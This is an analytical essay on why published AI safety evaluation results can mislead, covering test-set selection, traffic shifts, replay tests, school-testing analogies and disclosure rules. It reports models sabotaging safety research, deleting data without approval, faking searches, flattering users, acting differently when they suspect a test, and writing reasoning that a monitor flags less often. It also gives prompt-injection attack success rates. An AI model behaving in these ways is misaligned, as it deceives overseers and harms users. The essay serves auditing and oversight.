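| Prompts in the test | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Reduction in failures |
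|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 40% |
| The old model's 500 failures | 500 | 120 | 76% |
| The 680 failures of either model | 500 | 300 | 40% |

The 40% reduction holds for the whole pool, but the difference in percentage points shrinks from 29 on the combined failures to 2 on all 10,000 prompts, so the developer should also report the size of the original pool. If the models' answers vary between runs, the developer should either use the verdicts from the selection run or rerun both models on the combined set.

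The combined set has to be rebuilt for every new model. Suppose we add a third, equally safe model to the original example. It also has 500 failures, sharing 200 with each of the other two models, and 100 of these are common to all three. It would fail on only 300 of the 800 prompts in the combined set and score 62.5%, while the others score 37.5%. Using many models to choose cases doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic explains that for its older test of hidden instructions, Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. This makes the test less specific to one target, but a model released later can still benefit because none of its own failures influenced the selection.

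For attacks, there may be no fixed pool to search, so testers have to look for new ones against each model. They should have the same time, tools and number of attempts for both. A hypothetical result might be:

| Target during the search | Success against the old model | Success against the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 5% |
| New model | 15% | 60% |

The fair comparison tests each model with attacks developed against it, which gives a fall in success from 80% to 60%. The new model is more robust, but by much less than the fall from 80% to 5% seen when the old model's attacks are reused on it. The order of the searches also matters, because testers who attack the old model first will have had more practice by the time they reach the new one. Splitting testers into two groups that start with different models would reduce this problem.

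An automated attacker makes such searches easier, but it must be strong enough to find the weaknesses. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. By April 2026, the company's automated browser test was finding almost no successful attacks on Opus 4.6, yet professional testers could break four-fifths of the more complex environments. A low success rate for new attacks is therefore convincing only if the same attacker, with the same number of attempts, still succeeds against a model with known weaknesses.

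## Measuring change when the users' prompts also change

Developers also grade samples of real conversations after a release. Nobody picks these prompts for their difficulty, so the results show how often users receive a bad answer, which a test made of past failures cannot do. But the sample depends on what users ask, which changes from month to month.

### Why rates on live traffic move

To measure a live-traffic rate, a developer draws a random sample of responses from its product, grades them and reports the share that break a policy. Suppose that a model fails on 10% of sensitive prompts and 0.1% of all others, and that the sensitive share of its traffic falls from 2% to 1%:

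| Per 100,000 prompts | Sensitive | Other | All failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 failures in 2,000 | 98 failures in 98,000 | 298 | 0.298% |
| After | 100 failures in 1,000 | 99 failures in 99,000 | 199 | 0.199% |

The failure rate drops by a third even though the model is the same. The shift in prompts could even hide a decline in the model's safety. If the model had meanwhile started to fail on 14% of sensitive prompts, the overall rate would be 0.239%, still a fifth lower than before.

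Changes to the product have similar effects. In ChatGPT, a router chooses which GPT-5 model answers each message, and a smaller model takes over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models. Suppose the router in the example starts sending half of the sensitive prompts to a second model that also fails on 10% of them. The first model's failure rate falls from 0.298% to 0.200%, but the product's rate doesn't change.

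Misbehaviour rates in real use vary enough to complicate comparisons between models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the median variation during a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. New system prompts and other adjustments caused some of that variation, so changes in users' prompts don't explain all of it.

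To isolate the effect of the prompts, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from both its own period and the GPT-5.2 period, in the same simulated environment. The largest difference in any category's rate was a factor of about 2.5, which would be striking if a developer reported it as a safety improvement.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

A developer can remove the part of the change that comes from a known shift in prompts:

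1. Sort the prompts from both periods into strata, which are groups such as topics, languages or types of user.
2. Estimate the failure rate in each stratum, separately for each period.
3. Multiply both sets of rates by the same mix of strata and add up the results.

The adjusted rate for a period is the sum of *w*ₖ*r*ₖ over all strata, where *w*ₖ is the fixed weight of stratum *k* and *r*ₖ is its failure rate in that period. The behaviour part of Kitagawa's formula is similar, but it uses the average of two mixes instead of one chosen mix. With the old mix of 2% sensitive prompts, the unchanged model has an adjusted rate of 0.298% in both periods. For the model that got worse on sensitive prompts, the adjusted rate rises by about a quarter, from 0.298% to 0.378%, although the raw rate fell.

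A stratum can be compared only if it occurs in both periods. If the product gains a shopping agent in the second period, shopping tasks have no earlier failure rate. The developer can compare the strata that both periods share and report the new one separately, or run the old model on the new tasks. A very small stratum is nearly as bad as a missing one because its failure rate is so uncertain. With no failures in 50 conversations, the true rate could still be about 6%. Sampling rare, sensitive prompts more heavily and then weighting them back to their real share gives a more precise estimate for the same amount of grading.

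Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used the same calculation to compare demographic groups instead of periods. They audited how often 21 open-weight models refused prompts about each group. Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, which models refuse more, so a raw refusal rate exaggerates how sensitive a model is to the group itself. They therefore recomputed each group's rate with the same shares of toxic and harmless prompts. This changed the refusal rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. However, they divided prompts only into toxic and harmless, so a group whose toxic prompts were unusually blatant would still have an inflated rate.

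Any reweighting shares this weakness with Kitagawa's method. Suppose a third of the sensitive prompts are severe, with a failure rate of 20%, and the rest are mild, with a rate of 5%. The overall failure rate for sensitive prompts is then 10%. If the severe share drops to a sixth and the model stays the same, the overall rate falls to 7.5%. A developer that doesn't separate severe from mild prompts will wrongly credit the model with reducing failures by a quarter. Finer strata help, but no analyst can list every way in which one month's conversations differ from another's.

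The strata should also depend only on what the user wrote before the tested model replied. A model that calms a distressed user changes the rest of the conversation, so sorting by the whole conversation would move some of its successes out of the sensitive group. The sorting classifier must stay the same too. If a new version flags more harmless conversations as sensitive, the failure rate among flagged conversations will fall.

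### The pupils missing from Sweden's PISA results

International school tests have the same problem when the share of pupils tested changes. The OECD, which runs the PISA test of 15-year-olds, reports that Sweden's average mathematics score was more than 20 points higher in 2018 than in 2012. But the share of the target population that schools excluded after selection for the test also rose, from 3.84% to 9.84%.

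The OECD's *A review of the PISA 2018 Technical Standards in regards to exclusion* (2021) puts Sweden's total exclusion rate at 11.09%, above the 5% limit. The OECD accepted the data anyway because a large, temporary inflow of immigrants and refugees seemed to explain the excess. Schools may exclude pupils who are not native speakers, have limited command of the test language and have had less than a year of instruction in it. The OECD estimated how many pupils Sweden had excluded for language and how many could have qualified under that rule, and found the two numbers similar.

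Both numbers rested on assumptions, because Sweden had not disclosed the reasons for exclusions, citing its data protection law, and had no official count of pupils with less than a year of instruction in Swedish. That count also depends on when the year starts. A Swedish newspaper started from a pupil's arrival in the country, while the OECD counted only teaching in Swedish. Under the OECD's definition, pupils who had spent up to three years in school, partly in preparatory classes, could still qualify for exclusion.

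The Swedish National Audit Office's *The 2018 PISA survey* (2021) rejected migration as an explanation. The auditors also criticised the national education agency for no longer reporting the reasons for exclusion separately, which made mistaken exclusions harder to follow up.

Sweden's population registers offer a better test than either side's estimates. Johansson (2020), *Are the students' scores in PISA valid?*, linked the PISA sample to the registers' school results for the whole age group. Pupils in the sample had average grades 0.28 standard deviations above those of all pupils born in the same year. On national tests of Swedish and English, the difference was about 0.2. That corresponds to roughly 20 to 30 points on the PISA reading scale. Leaving recent immigrants out of the registers hardly changed the comparison, which supports the auditors.

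Only the change in the bias affects the trend, so subtracting all of those 20 to 30 points from the reported gain would be a mistake. They also reflect pupils who were absent on the day, about 14% of those due to take the test, and the 2012 sample had missing pupils too. Excluding a share *e* of pupils who would have scored *g* points below the tested ones raises the average by *e* × *g*. The rise in exclusions within schools therefore added about 6 points if *g* is 100, which is about one standard deviation, and 12 points if *g* is 200. It probably explains some, but not all, of the improvement in mathematics.

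The 2022 results fit this reading. Exclusions within schools fell to 6.26%. Skolkoll's *Sweden 2022*, a summary of OECD data, lists score drops since 2018 of 20 points in mathematics, 19 in reading and 5 in science. With a gap of 100 points, fewer exclusions would account for about 3.6 points in each subject, so most of the drop in mathematics and reading must have other causes.

Samples of chatbot traffic also exclude some conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people start to attach files to their most sensitive questions, the measured rate could improve because the sample no longer covers those questions. As in Sweden, a count of exclusions by reason would help readers notice this change.

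### Four designs behind published claims

OpenAI has published safety gains from four kinds of comparison, which differ in how well they control the prompts:

| Design | Control over the prompts | What can still mislead | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after on live traffic | None described | Changes in users, routing and other safeguards | 65–80% fewer poor responses in sensitive conversations |
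| A/B test | Random assignment of users to models | Chance, especially for rare problems | 69% and 75% less sycophancy |
| Fixed test set | Same prompts for both models | Prompts that differ from ordinary use | Sycophancy score down from 0.145 to 0.052 |
| Matched replay | Same real conversations, with a new reply from each model | Unrealistic simulation, or traffic that has since changed | 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra |

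Two of these designs produced the results on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages, gpt-5-main's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. The falls in early A/B tests were close to that, at 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Random assignment in the A/B tests gives both models a similar mix of users on average, so a change in who uses ChatGPT cannot explain those falls. Because the two designs agree, a large improvement is likely.

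The published results could still share a fault in the grader. OpenAI had scored the model's replies for sycophancy during training and rewarded low scores. If the same grader, or one like it, produced the published results, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader detects. OpenAI also gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the A/B tests. Randomisation balances the users, but a less flattering model may then lead some of them to send fewer or different messages, which changes the sample of responses.

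The claim about sensitive conversations has a weaker design. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company compared its October update with the August version of GPT-5 and estimated the change in responses that fell short of its guidelines. It describes neither random assignment nor a fixed mix of conversations. OpenAI also reported results on difficult conversations, graded by a model or by clinicians:

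| Fall in poor responses | Live traffic, against the August version | Difficult conversations graded by a model, against the August version | Difficult conversations graded by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 90% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 95% | 42% |

All nine figures show improvement, so there is little doubt that responses got better, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The clinicians compared the update with an older model, and two clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. The live-traffic figures may also reflect other changes. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and began routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the fall for self-harm to both the improved model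 and additional safeguards.

A change in users alone is unlikely to have produced a fall of 65%. If OpenAI's rate covers all traffic, about two-thirds of the problem conversations would have had to disappear within a few months. If it covers only sensitive conversations, those conversations would have had to become far milder. But a moderate shift could explain some of the fall, particularly because the school year began in many countries between the two versions. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect figures for such rare events, and that later measurements may not be comparable.

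### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Matched replay tests both models on the same realistic prompts, which removes differences in the mix of prompts. The developer takes real conversations, deletes everything after a certain user message and has both models write the next reply. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to the coding agent Codex. Because Codex uses tools, another language model simulated the tools' responses, sometimes by running code in a reconstructed workspace.

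A monitor then rated each run for misbehaviour. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol 73 flags at severity 3 or above, for actions such as deleting cloud data without approval, and gave Astra 34. The rate fell by 53%, from 0.135% to 0.063%. If no task produced one of these flags for both models, McNemar's statistic is (73 − 34)²/(73 + 34), or 14.2, and any overlap would make it larger. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided that the tasks are reasonably independent. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

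Even when two models get the same tasks, one may suspect a test more often and behave better because of it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model voiced this suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the gain, though unvoiced suspicion might. When a language model tried to tell Astra's simulated runs from the original ones, it mistook the simulation for the real run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

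The monitor is a bigger concern, because it judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to write incriminating reasoning. So some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that is harder to see. This should matter more for subtle deception than for serious cases such as deleting data, where the action itself reveals the misbehaviour.

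OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers set different tasks. A replay estimates how a model would behave in the sampled conversations, so it cannot include requests that people make only after a more capable model arrives.

Williams and colleagues compared replay's predictions with what happened after release. For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's tests made of difficult past prompts were right in 7 of 13, which is about chance. Replay was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did better than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases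 per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, mostly because the simulation differed from the live product.

Outsiders can attempt a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. In 63.9% of comparisons, the results correctly predicted which of two models would do better. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

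### When difficult tests and live traffic disagree

A new model can do worse on difficult conversations and better with ordinary users. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on a fixed test of emotional reliance. It did better in A/B tests on live traffic, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. GPT-5.1 Instant also did slightly worse on the fixed mental health test and slightly better on live traffic, but OpenAI had low confidence in the live traffic result.

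Both measurements can be correct. Suppose 99% of relevant conversations are ordinary and 1% are difficult. If a new model cuts the failure rate from 1.0% to 0.8% in ordinary conversations but raises it from 20% to 25% in difficult ones, the overall failure rate falls from 1.19% to 1.04%. The average user is better off, but people in difficult conversations, who may be at the greatest risk, are worse off. A developer should report both results, not just the more flattering one.

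Rare problems also make A/B tests imprecise. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a sample of one million messages for each model would contain about 300 of them. If the old model handles 10% of these badly and the new one 8%, the developer is comparing 30 failures with 24, a difference that easily arises by chance. OpenAI later said that online tests of GPT-5.5 Instant showed no increase in undesirable responses about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance, but this is only mildly reassuring for the same reason. In long conversations with simulated users, the model had scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in all three areas, and OpenAI planned to investigate the disparities.

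### Scores for populations that don't exist

Developers sometimes convert a score on difficult prompts into an estimate for ordinary ones. OpenAI does this in its test of gender stereotypes, which compares answers to users with typically male and typically female names. It chose prompts to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by 10. GPT-5.5 Instant's published score of 0.0101 therefore comes from a measured score of about 0.101.

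Dividing every model's score by ten does not affect how the models compare. But the result is the correct rate for ordinary traffic only if each model is ten times as biased on the difficult prompts, and that ratio can change. Suppose a model gives biased answers to 10% of difficult prompts and 1% of ordinary ones. If training halves the rate on difficult prompts but does not change the rate on ordinary ones, the converted score falls from 1% to 0.5%, though ordinary users see no improvement. To check the ratio, OpenAI would have to run each new model on a sample of ordinary prompts.

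Generating new prompts creates another artificial population. *SSP-Bench* compared models' safety rankings on an existing collection of fixed tests with their rankings on freshly generated harmful requests. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 14th of 14 listed models to 3rd, while GPT-4o fell from 6th to 12th. Across the models, the two rankings were practically unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.016 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones).

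Most of the disagreement seems to arise because the old ranking mixed two kinds of behaviour, not because the models had learned the old prompts. The old ranking averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two that check their output for harmful language. Models that refuse a lot write little for those two tests to score, which lowers their results. With only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670, which means that the two rankings agreed on roughly five in six pairs of models.

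The remaining disagreement isn't explained by chance in how the prompts were generated either. The researchers generated the safety test three times, and the resulting rankings agreed closely, with an average tau of about 0.93. The new prompts must therefore differ consistently from the old ones. One reason may be that the researchers favoured prompts on which models disagreed, which also helps explain why safety scores ranged over 47.7 points on the new test and only 14.1 on the old one. The 47.7-point range shows that the new test separates models well, but people sending ordinary requests would probably notice a much smaller difference.

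## Judging whether the changes favour the new model and what to disclose

A changed test doesn't necessarily flatter the newest model, and a change that does flatter it may still be an honest correction. A reader with a ledger of changes therefore has three separate things to find out:

| Question | Evidence needed | Do published system cards provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the counted cases change? | The developer's list of changes, or counts for both versions | Often |
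| Did the change raise the reported gain? | Results for both models on the cases that changed | Sometimes |
| Did the developer make the change for that purpose? | Dated records of who decided, why, and which scores they had seen | Rarely |

Removing prompts raises the reported gain if the new model's lead over the old one is smaller on the removed prompts than on the whole test. In this hypothetical example, the developer removes prompts for two reasons:

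| | Prompts | Old model's failures | New model's failures | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts run | 5,000 | 250 | 200 | 1.0 point |
| Removed as duplicates | 200 | 10 | 8 | 1.0 point |
| Removed as ambiguous | 100 | 10 | 40 | −30 points |
| Scored | 4,700 | 230 | 152 | 1.7 points |

Removing the duplicates doesn't change the lead, but removing the ambiguous prompts increases it by two-thirds. System cards almost never include the two middle rows. A bridge run of the older model doesn't replace those rows, because it leaves out the new model's score on the old test.

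### Why purpose is hard to establish

The new model failed on 40% of the ambiguous prompts and the old one on only 10%. Staff can produce this suspicious-looking gap without meaning to. If they read the new model's failures before a release, they will find flawed prompts among them, and nobody will look for flaws in the prompts the new model passed. A developer can avoid this by having reviewers judge prompts without knowing how any model answered.

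Even the school researchers, who had records for every pupil, could show only that schools responded to incentives, not what a particular head teacher intended. Outsiders know much less about AI developers. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic printed a review by Mythos Preview, which had compared a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview judged the section fair, but noted that staff had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other improvements, and that the section did not describe the reasoning behind those decisions.

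Developers sometimes explain their decisions later. Fable 5 launched with safeguards, hidden from users, that made it less useful for building rival models. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, and the blogger Zvi quotes its explanation in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower, which let it ship quickly with few false alarms, but that this was "the wrong tradeoff". That decision concerned a product, not a test, but readers would need a similar explanation for a removed prompt, even though it would still be the developer's own account of its motives.

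Choices that make the new model look worse are also evidence. Anthropic had found that models are more likely to act destructively when they continue a coding session they began themselves. A test built only from older models' sessions would therefore have made Mythos 5 look safer. Anthropic instead drew sessions from several Mythos and Opus versions and averaged the results, and Mythos 5 scored as more destructive than Opus 4.8.

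### The direction test

A single favourable change reveals little about a developer, but a long run of them might. The direction test looks for such a run:

1. Choose one older model as the comparison.
2. For each ledger entry, decide whether the change made the new model look better or worse against that model. Mark it "unknown" if the evidence isn't there.
3. Combine entries that came from the same decision.
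4. Count the entries in each direction, including those that hurt the new model.

If each entry were independently and equally likely to favour either model, all eight would favour the new model about once in 256 times, and at least seven would do so about once in 28 times.

Both conditions often fail. A single policy revision can merge two categories, replace prompts and rewrite the grader's instructions, which adds several entries to the ledger. If eight entries came from only three decisions, all of them would favour the new model by chance one time in eight.

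The odds may not be even either. Choosing cases that earlier models failed, for example, tends to favour the newest model even if nobody intends it. If ordinary practice gave each change a 70% chance of favouring the new model, all eight would favour it about once in 17 times. The test also ignores the size of each change, so seven trivial changes in the new model's favour would count for more than one large change against it.

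Here is the test applied to the June 2026 card, with Mythos Preview as the older model:

| Choice by Anthropic | Effect on Mythos 5 against Mythos Preview | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out Mythos Preview's results without thinking | Favours Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview had scored about a point higher without thinking |
| Adding results with updated browser safeguards | Favours Mythos 5 | Its deficit falls from 4.5 points to zero |
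| Using stronger browser attacks | Probably hurts Mythos 5 | Weaker attacks would probably have shown a smaller deficit |
| Not running Cybench, a test of hacking skill | About zero | The test was largely saturated |
| New prompts on violence | Unknown | No Mythos 5 score on the old prompts |
| Newer grader for malicious coding | Unknown | No Mythos 5 score from the old grader |
| Leaving out attacks by malicious users from Gray Swan's test | Unknown | No Mythos 5 score on them |

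Only three entries have a clear or probable sign, and they don't all point the same way. Even if all three favoured the new model, that would happen by chance one time in eight, so the test provides no evidence of a lean in this card. It mainly shows how many effects can't be determined from Anthropic's published figures. A favourable sign also doesn't show that a change was made to favour the new model. Leaving out the results from runs with thinking off widened Mythos 5's lead on harmful requests, but it also meant that both models were tested with thinking on.

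Some changes, such as a new model's greater awareness of being tested, don't come from the developer's decisions. cheema (November 2026) noted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had found signs of test awareness shaping Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. Without an estimate, readers can't tell which model the change favours.

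### A direction test on safety frameworks

The test works better with more entries. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) did something similar with safety frameworks, the documents that set out how developers will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

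Chance could not plausibly explain that result if the 306 changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, but changes made in the same revision are not independent. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the 12 revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, that would happen in at least nine of them about 7% of the time. Zhu also counted commitments that moved in both directions as weakened, and excluding them lowers the weakened share to 70%.

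Zhu also checked whether readers could identify each change and its direction from the developer's own account of the revision. They could not for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If developers describe changes to their tests in the same way, a list of disclosed changes will miss some of the least flattering ones, and the direction test will understate any tendency for the changes to favour the new model.

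Zhu does not infer intent from this, because the people who write change logs may be more eager to describe new commitments. The coding is also less reliable than the large sample suggests, because Claude models did the first pass and the repeat checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the seven developers.

### Were regressions hidden beneath a reassuring headline?

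The wording of a summary can favour a new model even when the detailed results are complete. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, made this criticism of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic did report safety regressions, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The card itself bears out part of this:

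| Regression named by CAISS | Detailed result | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of safety research | Mythos 5 continued sabotage already under way in 14% of cases, and Mythos Preview in 2% | Not mentioned |
| Hidden instructions | Browser attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview, without safeguards | Mentions three other tests but not this one |
| Conversations on self-harm | Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54%, and Mythos Preview in 70% | Mentions "some regressions" |

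CAISS's case is strongest on hidden instructions. Anthropic opened that section by calling the Mythos models its most resilient to date and Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model". Yet with the safeguards then in use, browser attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts on Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, and in 0.5% on Opus 4.8, which was also generally available. Anthropic's claim has some support, because Mythos 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in the coding and computer-use tests. But the executive summary mentions those two tests and Gray Swan's and omits the browser test, which had the worst result. Zvi, condensing that summary, wrote that the new models were similar to Mythos Preview on agentic safety, meaning safety when a model acts through tools.

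The sabotage claim is less fair. According to Simula, Mythos 5 is roughly seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research, but this leaves out an essential condition. The figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which uses two kinds of test. One checks whether a model sabotages safety research unprompted, and the other starts from reasoning and actions that already begin an attempt. The rates being compared, 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for older versions, come from the second kind. Mythos 5 did not sabotage anything in the unprompted test. The institute still called the increase noteworthy, because a model can drift into bad behaviour in real use and then persist.

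Anthropic did not include this result in its launch announcement, which described Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That description referred to a different, automated assessment. The card's alignment section does list the sabotage finding among its key points, where Anthropic says it did not find it "fully novel or actively dangerous".

The criticism is weakest on self-harm, because the regression appears in the executive summary. The 16-point fall is within the combined margin of error of about 19 points, but Anthropic's reviewers also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker after reading the conversations. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of conversations.

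Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to CAISS. CAISS found similar problems in the cards it reviewed from OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either company about comparisons between models.

### Disclosure rules that would make an audit routine

Most of the unknowns in the direction test would disappear if developers followed a few rules:

- **Counts at each stage.** Report how many prompts the developer wrote, removed, ran, graded and scored, with the reason for each loss and both models' failures among the removed prompts.
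- **Category weights.** Give each category's share of the total, so that readers can recalculate the score with a different mix.
- **A frozen common set.** Run a few hundred unchanged, secret prompts on every release.
- **Reruns of older models.** Run at least one older model on every new version of a test, and state the exact version and settings.
- **Notice before retirement.** Announce in one card that a test will go, and run the next model on it one last time.

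*Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a standard for recording tests of AI agents in which every score comes with a "drops manifest". The manifest lists the records and fields behind the score, the filters and exclusions, and the kinds of information lost. A system card could disclose its counts by including a short version of this manifest for each headline result.

The counts should also include cases that a different model answered. When Fable 5's safety filter blocked a request in Claude Code, the tool switched to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Through the API, the same filter returned a refusal. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators had to choose between scoring Fable 5 alone and scoring the product, including its refusals and replacement answers. Their scores are comparable only if they publish that choice and the number of cases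 it affected.

Anthropic and UK AISI already do some of what these rules require. Anthropic still reports results on older AI research tasks "for historical and trend comparison", although it no longer relies on them to judge risk. UK AISI reran all the sabotage tests on the released versions of the older models.

Announcing a test's retirement in advance would also help readers judge why the developer dropped it. If a developer commits to dropping a test before training the next model, that model's score cannot have influenced the decision.

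### What the 95% rule in schools did and did not prevent

American school law is a precedent for rules about missing cases. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, a school missed its yearly target if fewer than 95% of its pupils, or of any sufficiently large group of them, took the state tests. The law that replaced it in 2015 requires the pass rate to be calculated over at least 95% of pupils, even if fewer take the tests. If 85 of a school's 100 pupils take the test and 60 pass, the pass rate is 60 out of 95 (63%) rather than 60 out of 85 (71%).

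This removes most of the benefit of excluding many pupils, but enforcement has been weak. In 2015, about a fifth of eligible pupils in New York refused the state tests, and the federal government did not withhold the state's funding.

The rule also doesn't stop schools from moving pupils to an easier test, because pupils who take an approved alternative still count as participants. Alpert, writing for the news site Voice of San Diego, reported that the number of California pupils taking one alternative test rose from 39,000 to 184,000 in four years. Doug McRae, who had overseen the design of standardised tests, estimated that accounting for this shift reduced the statewide gain from 2.05% to 1.6%. By that estimate, the shift produced a little over a fifth of the reported gain.

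In San Diego, the share of pupils in eligible grades who took the alternative English test rose from 4.9% to 5.8% in a year, while the share meeting the state's standards rose by 2.5 points. Even if all the additional pupils would have failed the ordinary test, their absence from it would explain only about one point of that rise in those grades. San Diego's officials also expected only a minor adjustment.

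A 95% rule would be far too loose for a safety benchmark. If a model fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts, a developer allowed to leave out 50 could remove every failure and report a perfect score. The allowance has to be much smaller than the failure rate. A simpler rule would let developers exclude any cases they like, provided they also publish the score with every excluded case counted as a failure. Prompts, like pupils, can move to another test, so the counts should show where removed prompts went.

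### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on new models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the reports must include the results of catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how any outside evaluators were involved, and developers can meet this requirement with a system card that contains this information. The law does not require case counts, category weights or reruns of older models. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so most tests of self-harm, hate or sexual content are outside its scope.

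Before passing the bill, the California Legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An analysis for the California Assembly lists other amendments, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The good-faith exemption makes purpose legally important, but purpose is what system cards explain least well. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures, so publishing detailed case counts would remain voluntary even if it became best practice.

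New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents rather than on how developers calculate evaluation scores.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a ledger, though it applies to developers' frameworks. Zhu says developers that sign the code must review their framework at least once a year, attach a change log to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu argues that neither goes far enough, because a developer can explain why it revised a framework without listing the changes. Readers could not identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect,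 and 67% in the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, or publish a marked-up copy of the text. The same requirement would suit system cards, where each line would record a change the developer had acknowledged.

### The costs of disclosure

These rules carry little risk of leaking the test, because counts and weights reveal no prompts. The frozen set has to stay secret, but a developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any edit to the file changes the code, so an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that it is the original. The hash cannot show whether anyone trained on the prompts, so it would be safer for an outside body to hold the set and run the test.

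Detailed results can also help attackers by showing them where to concentrate, for example if a developer reports that a model fails unusually often on one narrow weapons topic. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, SB 53 already lets developers redact material from their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A disclosure rule could allow the same redactions if the developer states how many cases they cover and gives the full figures to a regulator or auditor.

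Some tests take much more computation to rerun than others. Anthropic's coding test of hidden instructions makes 8,000 attempts against one model in a single setting (40 scenarios with 200 attempts each), and each attempt can involve many steps. A frozen set of 300 single prompts, run ten times, needs only 3,000 short answers. Developers could rerun older models on the small tests every time and on the large ones only when those tests change.

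Voluntary disclosure also puts the developer that discloses most at a disadvantage. CAISS drew its evidence of regressions from results that Anthropic had chosen to publish, including those of an outside institute. A developer that had left them out would have given its critics less evidence. Requiring every large developer to publish the same figures would remove the advantage of withholding them.
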